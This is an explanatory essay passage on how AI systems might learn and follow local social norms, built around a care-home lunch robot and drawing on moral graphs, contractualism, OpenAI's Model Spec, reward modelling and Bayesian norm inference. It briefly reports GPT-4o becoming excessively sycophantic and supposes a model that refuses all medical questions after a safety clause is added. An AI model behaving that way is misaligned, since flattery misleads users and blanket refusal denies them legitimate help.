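To see whether values carried over to new situations, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants some cards from their own scenario and some from the other two. Participants chose the two kinds about equally often, 38.2 and 38.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that the values aren't tied to one scenario, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish a scenario about abortion from one about unfinished homework. The software had already selected cards similar to the participant's own, which would narrow any difference between the two rates.

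The interview can also lose the local norm itself. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish values from norms, and the interviewer tries to move from rules to the good they protect. A resident of Home B who began with "eldest first" might end up with a card about noticing chances to acknowledge a long life. The card would help the robot when the eldest is ill in bed, but on an ordinary day the robot needs the rule, which the card leaves out. A home could keep both by recording its rules separately and using the graph to interpret them.

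### Rules that people could accept

Contractualist models select the rule that the people affected by it would agree to. They draw on philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon, who argued that an act is wrong if every principle that allows it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Real negotiation is slow, so Sydney Levine and colleagues have proposed that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, spending more effort on some decisions than on others. Edelman and colleagues describe two of the methods. In virtual bargaining, the system simulates a negotiation. In universalisation, it works out what would happen if everyone in the same position acted the same way.

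Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied the second method in people in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). Participants read about a lake where anglers could use a new, much more effective hook. One person using it would do no harm, but if many did, the fish would run out. Participants judged it less acceptable for a man to use the hook when many other anglers also wanted to than when few did, even though his own catch would be harmless either way.

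This kind of reasoning would change what the lunch robot does. Suppose one resident of Home A asks for her plate first because her daughter is about to telephone, and another asks because he is hungry. Either request would mean passing over four people, so a penalty for each person passed over would be the same for both. A contractualist robot could still agree to the first request and refuse the second. Few residents have a call at lunchtime, so the queue would survive if the robot served all of them early. But nearly all the residents are hungry, so there would be no queue if it did the same for everyone who was hungry.

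Edelman and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could help AI moderators. A moderator that rigidly enforces a rule against slurs will also ban members of a minority who use a slur they have reclaimed for themselves. If it considered whether it could justify the rule to everyone affected, it might recognise an exception.

The agreement people would make can differ from their actual expectations. Simulated residents of Home B might agree to serve meals in order of arrival because it saves two minutes and treats everyone alike. The real residents would still expect the eldest to eat first, and would be offended if she didn't. A robot could use a contractualist model to decide on exceptions while taking the custom from the residents. If it also used the model to choose the serving order, it would be reforming the home's norms.

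### Cost, translation and neutrality

The amount of computation a thick account requires depends on the method. With 20 residents there are about 2.4 quintillion possible serving orders, so no robot could simulate a negotiation over all of them in time to serve the soup, although it could compare a few simple rules. Moral graph elicitation requires less computation. At 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per person, interviewing all 20 residents would take a total of five hours and 700,000 tokens. However, residents with dementia might find the interview impossible, and the system would still have to identify the context each time it acted.

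Critics can also say that anything a thick account recommends can be rewritten as a utility function, as Dreier and Portmore showed for moral theories. Defenders need not deny this. Klingefjord and colleagues intend their graph as the basis for an objective function. In one training method they suggest, software identifies a conversation's context and finds the highest-ranked value for it, and people or a model then score possible replies by how well they fit that value. Edelman and colleagues also count utility functions with an added representation of norms as thick models.

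A system can therefore use a thick account to produce the numbers that it then maximises. The thick account provides a way to choose the features and to score cases that nobody listed. In the lunch examples, the thick and thin robots chose differently only where the designer hadn't foreseen something, such as the visitor's train or the eldest's illness.

Neutrality is harder to defend. Edelman and colleagues argue that eliciting preferences requires assumptions about what is worth caring about, because someone has to choose which of the endless possible comparisons to ask about. The same argument applies to their own methods, since requiring values to be more than instrumental, or ranking them by wisdom, favours people who think about morality in those terms. Someone who holds that abortion is murder, whatever the girl's circumstances, could complain that the interview had replaced that view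 with a milder one.

Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence against that complaint. They used a language model to rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, and found no correlation between the rating and how well participants thought their values expressed what they cared about. But people who have just spent 15 minutes editing a card may be inclined to approve of it, and the finding comes from a single country.

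A method that looks for the reasons behind norms will also struggle where people don't share reasons. Leibo and colleagues cite research on a Jain ritual in India in which worshippers place a flower on an idol. Some said they did it to become pure like the flower, others that the scent made worship more pleasant, and others that it had no meaning and was simply what Jain worshippers do. If the residents of Home B gave equally varied answers about the serving order, a robot could still follow the custom by completing the pattern, but it would have no agreed purpose to guide it when the eldest waved her neighbour ahead.

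Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. When Klingefjord and colleagues published, they were still training a model on a new, larger graph and didn't yet know whether people would prefer it. A useful test would give two lunch robots the same information about Home B, but have only one represent what the first plate means, and then compare what they do at the first lunch after the eldest resident dies.

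## Norms in written specifications and in training data

Companies that deploy language models mostly rely on two methods simpler than thick models of value. They write down how they want a model to behave, and they train it on large numbers of human judgements. Before either step, the model has usually learned a good deal about manners from the text it was trained to predict.

Suppose the lunch robot speaks using such a model, and Homes A and B are in different countries that share a language. In Home A, everybody would call an 84-year-old resident named Margaret Hill "Margaret", and "Mrs Hill" would sound cold. In Home B, she would be "Mrs Hill", and a newcomer who called her "Margaret" would seem to be talking down to her.

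### Local custom in the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The five core values in the revised text are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI added a default on following social norms.

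OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it did so because the right way to reply depends on the user's language, culture and personal preferences, and the user's comments and context are the evidence for these. Under the default on social norms, the model must still find out what to call Mrs Hill.

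OpenAI's chain of command, a ranking of instructions, determines who may change a default. Each policy in the Spec and each instruction a model receives has an authority level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. "Developer" here means a business that builds an application on the model, or an operator in the sense used so far. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

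OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the levels work. Operators and users cannot override the hard rules at the top, most of which forbid things like contributing to physical harm or breaking the law. Everything else is a default, the model's best guess at what people want when they haven't said. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which change only if someone explicitly asks. Tone is a guideline-level default, which hints can change.

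OpenAI (2025) also limited how far it may adapt its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to local custom. Except where the law requires it, such adaptation may not override anything above guideline level. This limit is one of the Spec's red-line principles, which thezvi reports are unchanged. OpenAI may therefore make ChatGPT more formal in one country than in another, but it may not make ChatGPT less truthful to suit a country where people find bluntness rude.

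In thezvi's view, the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, and the October revision probably widened the difference. If the robot's voice followed a rule of action, it would start by looking for the norm on forms of address, while a description of good character would lead it to start with what a considerate person would call Mrs Hill. It would need the same local knowledge either way, because a considerate person would call her Margaret in Home A and Mrs Hill in Home B.

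### What to call Mrs Hill

Suppose Mrs Hill lives in Home B and asks the robot what is for lunch. The hard rules don't cover how to address her. The manager, who is the operator, has typed "Use titles and surnames", so the robot answers, "Soup, Mrs Hill."

Mrs Hill replies, "Call me Margaret." The manager's instruction has more authority than hers, so a robot that looked only at authority levels would refuse to use her first name. But OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If the manager wanted the robot to treat residents with respect, he probably wouldn't want it to argue with a resident about her own name, so the robot should probably call her Margaret. If he had added "even if a resident asks you not to", perhaps because other people at the table would be shocked, the robot should keep saying Mrs Hill and might explain why.

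If she changes her mind on Friday and asks for "Mrs Hill" again, the later request counts, because a new instruction replaces an older one at the same level. thezvi discusses an example in which a user asks the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. The model should check whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model shouldn't ask when the same user orders cupcakes for a child's class, since the original request wasn't about those.

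In Home A, the manager hasn't typed anything, but the robot could infer from the way the staff talk that first names are normal. In OpenAI's view, a model that takes instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, but one that privately decides what people "really" want undermines their control. When helping someone compare job offers, for example, the model may assume they still want the predictable hours they once mentioned, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

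A robot that doesn't know which kind of home it is in can't rely on "May I call you Margaret?" being a neutral question. Asking works in Home A, but in Home B it may be presumptuous, as it would be from a new member of staff.

The October text also contains worked examples of norms about personal information. In one, described by Clubic, a user who told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant wants a message asking her colleagues to change restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. In another, the model helps plan a birthday for a friend, Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. It suggests ramen and mini-golf, and the invitation doesn't mention that he stopped drinking.

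These examples fit Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, and one uses her term. In that example, a user who has told one restaurant about a severe peanut allergy asks the model to order pad thai from somewhere nearby. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is a bad answer. Telling the new restaurant about it without asking the user is also bad, and OpenAI labels this a failure to respect contextual integrity. The good answer is to ask the user first.

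thezvi considers this a poor example because pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, so someone allergic to them would be unlikely to order it. More broadly, he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Local norms produce many difficult cases. Almost anyone would leave a colleague's pregnancy out of a message about lunch, but people from different places would disagree about whether to ask Mrs Hill before using her first name.

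### The case against plain text

Edelman and colleagues call this way of specifying behaviour "values-as-text", and count both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitutional method as examples. They object that a string of words doesn't explain what a value is or how one value relates to another. In their example, a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers to help the student pass, refuse to help the student learn, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which, so the model matches the request to patterns in its training data and may respond differently next time.

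The phrase "relevant social and professional norms" leaves a similar choice open in Home B because it covers both kinds of norm without ranking them. The country's etiquette and the home's custom both favour "Mrs Hill". But care workers may have a professional norm of calling each resident whatever she prefers, and Mrs Hill prefers "Margaret".

Adding text to a specification can make a model's behaviour harder to predict. Edelman and colleagues point out that knowing how a model behaves with two principles doesn't tell a developer how it will behave with three, and that when it does something harmful, it is hard to tell which principle it misread. If someone adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. Edelman and colleagues don't think having the model ask follow-up questions solves the problem, because a model with no account of what a norm is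 can't judge whether the answer describes one.

A model can also influence the answers it gets. Suppose the robot asks a tired resident of Home B whether it may use her first name, and she shrugs and says yes. The transcript records her agreement but doesn't show whether she already had that preference or the robot suggested it to her.

Edelman and colleagues also worry about people who want to influence a specification. When platforms ask the public to state their values in free text, some write slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police". A slogan may express loyalty to a political side or a considered view about children's welfare or neighbourhood safety, and readers can't tell which from the words alone. Because a free-text specification allows any sentence, including slogans, it gives an advantage to whoever is best at political messaging.

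The best reply is that models interpret ordinary language well, an ability that Edelman and colleagues themselves call remarkable. They also grant that people without technical training can read and update text. For example, a care-home manager can write "Use titles and surnames" herself, but she would need a specialist to change a moral graph.

OpenAI's March post gives further reasons for writing rules down. The company intends the Spec mainly for human readers, who can use it to tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and object either way. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all the difficult decisions and nobody could debate them beforehand. OpenAI doubts that greater intelligence would remove the need for written rules, since intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values.

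The Spec also has more structure than the texts Edelman and colleagues mostly criticise. They exempt law from their objection because it includes precedents, roles and procedures for interpretation. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution together with its case law, and supplies authority levels, lists of considerations for grey areas, and paired examples of good and bad replies. This partly answers the objection, because the authority levels help to settle whose instruction counts when the manager and Mrs Hill disagree. But they don't help the robot choose between two customs when neither person has given an instruction. For that, it would need to know what each custom is for.

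A good specification also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's specification prohibited sycophancy. According to OpenAI, such gaps can arise because training lags behind a new version of the specification, accidentally teaches the opposite of what it requires, or leads a model to learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. Training also can't cover every situation, which matters most for local norms because there are so many localities. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of the specification, and that the company is exploring new training methods.

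OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with a set of scenarios. It reports that compliance has improved over time, and that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The scenarios are meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. A few examples can test whether a model knows that it should respect a custom, but are too few to measure how often it identifies the right one across thousands of homes.

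The contents of a written specification depend on who is consulted. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave, but it is unlikely to have included anyone from either dining room.

### When 60 per cent of raters agree

Developers also train models on people's ratings, which can contain norms that nobody has put into words. Suppose 60 per cent of the raters come from Home A's country and 40 per cent from Home B's. They compare two greetings that differ only in the name, without knowing which home the robot is in, and each rater picks the form that is polite where she lives. "Margaret" wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Under the usual assumption about how people choose, with β at 1, the reward model learns a difference in score of

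r(Margaret) − r(Mrs Hill) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

A system that always chose the greeting with the higher score would say "Margaret" to everyone in both countries, even though only 60 per cent of the raters preferred it.

In practice, developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best policy under this penalty satisfies

new odds = old odds × exp(0.41/τ)

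where the odds are those of "Margaret" against "Mrs Hill", and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the two names were equally likely before training and τ is 1, the model says "Margaret" 60 per cent of the time. If τ is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it says "Margaret" 98 per cent of the time. The stronger penalty preserves the raters' disagreement but doesn't help the residents. A robot that says "Margaret" 60 per cent of the time in each home gets the name wrong 40 per cent of the time in Home A and 60 per cent of the time in Home B.

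The developer can fix this by adding the country to the reward model's input. If 95 per cent of the raters from each country prefer their own country's custom, the model learns a reward difference of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in favour of "Margaret" in one country and the same difference in favour of "Mrs Hill" in the other.

The repair depends on the robot knowing where it is. It can't tell from the language, and the company may not have passed on the address. Suppose the robot assigns probability p to being in Home A's country. The two learned differences are equal and opposite, so a robot that maximises its expected score says "Margaret" whenever p is above 50 per cent.

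That threshold is probably too low. Residents of Home B might mind a "Margaret" three times as much as residents of Home A mind an unnecessary "Mrs Hill". The expected offence from "Margaret" is then 3(1 − p), compared with p from "Mrs Hill", so the robot should use the first name only if p is above 75 per cent. Comparisons record which greeting each rater preferred, but not how bad the other one was. A developer could find that out by asking raters how rude each greeting would be, as Krupka and Weber did with their four-point scale.

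The country is also only a stand-in for the group whose norm applies. Some residents of Home A may have grown up in Home B's country and dislike strangers using their first names. A home run by a religious order might use titles in a country where other homes don't. The developer could label each rating with the home instead, but collecting 50 comparisons from each of 10,000 homes would require half a million comparisons for a single question about names.

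### Describing a dog and judging it

The wording of the raters' question also affects what a model learns. A developer who wants to detect violations might ask raters only for facts and then apply the rule to their answers, since facts seem less open to bias. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues tested this approach in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023). In one comparison, described in a University of Toronto summary, some participants marked which dogs were large, badly groomed or aggressive. Others judged whether the dogs were fit to live in an apartment, under a rule based on those same features.

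Participants marked the features more readily than they found violations. A person may agree that a dog is large and still think it would be fine in an apartment. Models trained on the factual labels therefore predicted more violations than models trained on people's judgements of whether the dogs broke the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the gap came from differences in how people handled controversial cases, or from the people who described the dogs lacking information about the setting. The gap was still there on items where participants disagreed a good deal, and giving the describers more context didn't close it.

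The same thing could happen in a dining room. Suppose Home A has a rule against shouting at lunch, and raters hear raised voices in 30 of 100 recordings. The residents would say only 18 of these broke the rule, because in the other 12 somebody was calling to a deaf neighbour or laughing at a joke. A robot trained to treat every raised voice as a violation would be wrong in 40 per cent of the cases it flagged, and residents might well find it interfering.

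Judgements of violations are harder to collect. Any rater can tell whether someone raised their voice, but judging whether they raised it too much for Home A requires knowing that home. Participants in the experiment also had a stated rule to apply, which a rater watching lunch in an unfamiliar home would not have. Asking outsiders whether something was "inappropriate" would avoid the harshness that comes from using factual labels, but their answers would reflect their own norms.

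The result may also matter for written specifications, because a developer can have people grade a model's answers against the text. Graders who check whether an answer contains features the text warns about may be stricter than graders who judge whether the answer breaks the rule. For instance, a grader who ticks "uses a first name without permission" would penalise the robot in Home A for doing what everyone there does.

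### What a model knows before anyone instructs it

An instruction to follow relevant norms can only work if the model has information about those norms or can find it. Much of this information comes from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes etiquette guides, novels, advice columns and arguments about whether somebody was rude. A model can learn from these that people take off their shoes in some houses and that calling an older person by her first name can offend.

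But people write about some norms far more than others. They seldom write down what everybody takes for granted, and may mention a custom only when it surprises a visitor or somebody breaks it. Communities that publish more online also contribute more of the training text. If three-quarters of the relevant passages in the robot's language come from Home A's country, a model with no other information about where it is will tend to say "Margaret". The cause is the same as with the raters, except that here the larger group is the one that writes more.

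A researcher can test how well a model's judgments match local norms by describing a situation to the model, asking how appropriate an act would be, and comparing its answer with the average answer in a survey. The survey results have to be separate for each country. Serramia and colleagues got opposite results for Sweden and Albania on adoption by same-sex couples, so a model that gave the average of the two would match the survey results of neither country.

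Averages within a country can mislead in the same way. Suppose that calling residents by their first names has an appropriateness of 0.9 in two-thirds of a country's care homes and −0.9 in the other third. The national average is 0.3, or mildly appropriate, which is not the norm in any of the homes. A model that answers 0.3 still gets a perfect score on a test of national norms.

Information about the country may therefore help less than one would expect. If 70 per cent of homes in Home A's country use first names and 30 per cent in Home B's country do, with equal numbers of homes in each, a robot that always says "Margaret" is right in half of all homes. A robot that follows the majority custom in each country is right in 70 per cent. One that follows each home's own custom would be right in all of them, so information about the country provides only 20 of the 50 percentage points the robot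 could gain.

Knowledge of national norms can even be a disadvantage if the model relies on it too heavily. Suppose most people in Home B's country queue for food. A robot that has learned this may treat residents who are waiting for the eldest as a slow queue, and start serving whoever arrived first. Better knowledge of the country may make the robot more confident in this mistake.

In its March post, OpenAI acknowledges that a model is limited to what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation. In an office, it may not know that the team always copies in the manager, or that nobody answers messages after six. An employee could tell it, and many operators include such norms in their instructions.

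But people are bad at listing norms they follow without thinking. The manager of Home B remembered to mention titles because he had once heard a new carer get them wrong. It may not occur to him to mention that the eldest is served first, since nobody who works there has ever needed to be told. No one has written about lunch in Home B either, so the model can't have learned this norm from its training text.

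## Inferring a local norm from behaviour and sanctions

The lunch robot could still learn Home B's serving order by watching lunch. Its makers would specify only that it should learn the local norms and follow them, which would work even in a home with a custom they had not imagined. But the robot needs some idea of how to recognise a norm from behaviour, because much of what it sees at lunch will be habit, convenience or accident.

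### What a group punishes

In 2012 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, proposed a theory that gives the robot something to look for. It tries to explain why ordinary people punish and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. As an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute restates the theory, a group classifies behaviour as punishable or not, and its members mock, criticise or exclude anyone who does something punishable, even if they weren't harmed themselves. Self-interested people then comply by avoiding whatever the others reliably punish.

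Suppose a new carer in Home B serves a younger man first, and the residents at the next table stop talking to her. She will probably serve the eldest first the next day, even if she thinks the custom is silly.

Researchers still disagree about why people take the trouble to punish. People may have an innate taste for punishing, fear being punished themselves if they don't, or want to show that they still support the group's rules.

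To punish the same things, members need a shared source of classifications, which Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution. It can be entirely tacit, in which case a newcomer has to watch what people do, avoid and punish, or ask them. Small bands of hunter-gatherers probably relied on custom and group discussion. Larger societies keep producing behaviour that custom doesn't cover. In Patel's *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025), Hadfield imagines a group that disapproves of people who sit under a tree while others work. When a bow maker stops making bows to supervise apprentices, somebody has to decide whether that counts as laziness. Groups have turned to elders, councils, legislatures and courts for such decisions. In the theory, members will only coordinate their punishment on these decisions if the institution has attributes such as clarity, stability and neutrality.

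Home B has no residents' committee that rules on lunch, so the robot cannot ask one what the norm is. It needs what Hadfield calls normative competence, which is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust its actions. Normative compliance, the disposition to follow the norms it finds, is a separate property. A further question is whether a sanction such as a frown gives an AI system any reason to change its behaviour.

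*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that a sanction informs its target and also everyone who sees it or hears about it later, so a robot could learn a norm when a carer gets a frown for breaking it.

### Silly rules

Suppose Home B does have the custom that the robot enters by the left-hand door. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call such a rule silly, meaning that following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. A speed limit, by contrast, is an important rule, because other people are safer when a driver obeys it. The people who follow a silly rule may still care about it a great deal.

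The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out which steps make arrows fly well would probably not smoke the feathers, and might use bright ones. One man does use bright feathers, and the others mock him, which is better evidence of a rule than the dark feathers alone.

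Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why groups have so many silly rules. Members don't know what share of the others would punish a violation, and they benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half would. When two members meet, a randomly chosen rule applies, and each learns whether the other is a punisher. If the rule is important, the member it protects gains 1 point if the other would enforce it and loses 1 if not. If the rule is silly, they learn the same thing, but neither gains or loses points.

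A member who has counted α punishers and β non-punishers estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β). The counts include imaginary people who represent her initial beliefs. In a settled group she starts with counts of 30 and 20, so meeting one non-punisher lowers her estimate only from 0.60 to 0.59. After a shock to her confidence she starts with 1.2 and 0.8, and the same meeting lowers it from 0.60 to 0.40. She may then leave a group that was working well. But if nine in ten meetings involve silly rules, she risks a loss in only one of every ten chances to learn.

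The simulations used 1,000 groups of 100 agents. When 60 per cent of agents were punishers, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions involved silly rules still existed 250 time steps after a shock of this kind, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules tended to collapse or lose most of their members. When only 40 per cent were punishers, leaving was the right choice, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. Silly rules had these benefits only when enforcement was a small burden. When members were already confident about one another, silly rules only added to the burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to collapse as it grew.

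Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, got a similar result with agents that learned everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types of berry was poisonous, and an agent that ate it began to get only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. In some groups eating this berry was taboo, and the other agents saw an agent that ate it change colour. Any agent that then hit the offender with a punishing beam gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. Other groups had an additional taboo on a harmless berry.

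Agents in groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one avoided the poison better than groups with only the first taboo, apparently because the second gave them more practice at punishing and being punished. Some groups with one taboo also went back to punishing innocent agents, which didn't happen in the groups with two. But the extra taboo raised the groups' total reward only in the middle stages of training, since punishment reduces reward.

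These agents didn't have to work out what the taboos were, because the game marked offenders by changing their colour. The experiment shows that a silly rule can help agents learn to enforce and obey a given classification. That is easier than discovering a classification in a setting such as a dining room, where offenders aren't visibly marked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of two errors an AI system could make. One is to expect silly and important rules to vary equally from place to place. A robot that moves to a new home should expect the rules about medicines to be much the same, but it can infer little from its old home's left-hand door rule about which door the new household expects people to use. The other error is to treat all enforced rules as equally important. If a fire drill makes it impossible to follow every rule, the robot should break the door rule before the rules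 about medicines. They also ask whether people would have less evidence about whether their group still enforces any rules if many machines ignored the silly ones.

Arbitrary rules are also useful to researchers because, as *Reading the Room* (2026) explains, a language model that follows a newly invented rule must have learned it during the test and not from its training text.

### Sixty-eight candidate rules

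Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer norms from other agents' behaviour, without any sanctions. They call the setting a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act at each step, their actions together change a shared environment, and each agent has its own reward function. To this they add norms. Each norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it didn't.

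The agents live in a simulated orchard and get 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty, and parts of the land belong to particular agents. A learner joins three experienced agents that all follow the same five norms. One norm forbids taking apples from another agent's land, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

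The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated by combining features of the orchard. Some of the rules, such as "don't move while facing north", are not sensible. The learner gives each rule a prior probability of 5 per cent. It also assumes that the other agents know the norms and follow them while pursuing their own rewards. This assumption may be false, since the others may be learning too, but it saves the learner from guessing what each of them believes.

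After seeing an agent take action a, the learner updates its belief in each rule ν:

P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) · P(ν), with P(a | ν) ∝ exp(Q_ν(a))

Q_ν(a) is the total reward the agent could expect after action a if ν were the only norm, including a penalty for breaking it. The second formula is the Boltzmann choice rule again, with β = 1.

In a simplified example, an agent can either eat an apple on a neighbour's land, worth 1, or walk past it, worth 0. Without a norm, the probability that it walks past is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If taking the apple breaks a norm and brings a penalty of 1, both options are worth 0 and the probability rises to 0.5. Each time an agent walks past the apple, the learner's odds that the norm exists are multiplied by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86. Ten refusals would raise the learner's belief in the norm from 5 to over 95 per cent. Walking past bare ground provides no evidence,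 because the agent's own desires already explain it.

The learner must then act on beliefs that are still uncertain. In principle it maximises

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

where R is its own reward, C(ν) is the cost it attaches to breaking rule ν, and ν(h) is 1 if its history h breaks the rule. To save computation, the learner in this experiment simply complied with every rule it believed with at least 95 per cent probability. It normally planned for apples while respecting the prohibitions. When an obligation came into force, such as cleaning a dirty river, it switched to planning for that until it had finished.

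The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps, after seeing at most 900 actions by experienced agents. Earlier methods that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, because the learner could see everything, had a good model of the orchard, and had a list that included the correct norms. The learner also needed more computation per step.

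The learner also accepted too many rules. By the end it had accepted an average of 83 per cent of the five real norms, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real, so about nine of its 13 or so rules were spurious. Some of these were harmless, since anyone who must clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty must also clean it when it is 40 per cent dirty. Others were accidental, such as the rule that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The learner inferred this because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody had ever moved under those conditions.

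The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time. After 300 steps the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, because it took the failures as evidence against the norm.

Norms for particular roles were harder to pass on when new agents replaced old ones. A prohibition on overpicking that applied to everyone survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The groups forgot the role-specific obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because there were only one or two agents in each role to learn from. The lunch robot has the same difficulty, since only a few carers serve the food.

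### Four lunches and a reprimand

The robot can do a similar calculation for Home B. Suppose it begins with even odds between "eldest first is a norm here" and "there is no norm", and records only whether the eldest gets the first plate. If there is a norm, she gets it at 95 per cent of lunches, allowing for slips. If there isn't, she still gets it half the time, because she often sits near the hatch. Each lunch at which she eats first therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After four such lunches they are

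1.9⁴ ≈ 13 to 1

in favour of the norm, a probability of about 93 per cent.

Now suppose the robot has watched no lunches, serves a younger resident first, and gets a reprimand. The chance of a reprimand is 0.6 if there is a norm and 0.02 if there isn't, since somebody may just be in a bad mood. The odds of a norm become 0.6/0.02 = 30 to 1, which is higher than five lunches of watching would give. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast in their simulated community, where compliance narrows down the possible norms but sanctions give direct evidence of what is forbidden.

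A reprimand to a carer is weaker evidence for the norm, because the carer's own choice is evidence against it. Serving someone else first multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the reprimand multiplies them by 30, so together they triple the odds. If nobody objects, the combined multiplier is 0.1 × 0.4/0.98, or about 0.04. One unpunished violation would therefore change the odds from 13 to 1 in favour of the norm to nearly 2 to 1 against it.

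How certain the robot needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose its objective includes a penalty of 7 minutes for a violation, and p is the probability that the norm exists. Serving whoever is nearest then scores −10 − 7p, and serving by age scores −16, so the robot should follow the custom once p exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Three lunches are enough to pass that threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it would need five lunches, or ten if it had also started with a probability of only 5 per cent.

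The robot could learn faster by breaking the order on purpose to see whether anyone objects, but this would slight the eldest resident, and asking a carer would usually be easier.

### Where the inference breaks

The calculation depends heavily on the 0.5. Suppose the eldest takes tablets with food at noon, so carers would serve her first at 95 per cent of lunches even without a norm. The two probabilities would then be equal, and even a thousand lunches would provide no evidence either way. A robot that kept using 0.5 would become almost certain of a norm that might not exist.

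In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) therefore have their system record how common a behaviour is separately from whether people permit it. Cheating, for instance, is common, but few people think it permissible. They also describe a child at a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone reacting. The first child can rule out a prohibition but can't tell whether throwing shells is required or optional. Their system can represent this by assigning belief to the pair "required or optional" without dividing it between the two. Similarly, if nobody minds when the eldest eats first, the lunch robot can't tell whether that is required or optional.

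People also make the opposite mistake of treating advice as a rule. In the experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants learned that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable, and passed the message on. Teachers increasingly shortened it to just "don't", and by the fourth generation learners reliably thought that the action was impermissible and that people would punish it. A robot that hears "Don't go past the window table" on a day when the floor is wet could make the same mistake and keep avoiding the table long after the floor has dried.

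Strong norms can also produce very little evidence of punishment. If somebody in Home B breaks the order at one lunch in 200, and 60 per cent of violations draw a reprimand, the robot will see about one reprimand a year.

Even when people punish a violation, the robot may miss it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies. In Home B, a sanction might be a cool "thank you" or a complaint to the manager after the robot has left. Suppose the robot notices only a third of the reprimands, so its chance of noticing one after a real violation is 0.2. After serving someone out of turn three times and noticing no reaction, it should put the odds against the norm at less than 2 to 1. If it assumes that it notices everything, it will put them at about 15 to 1.

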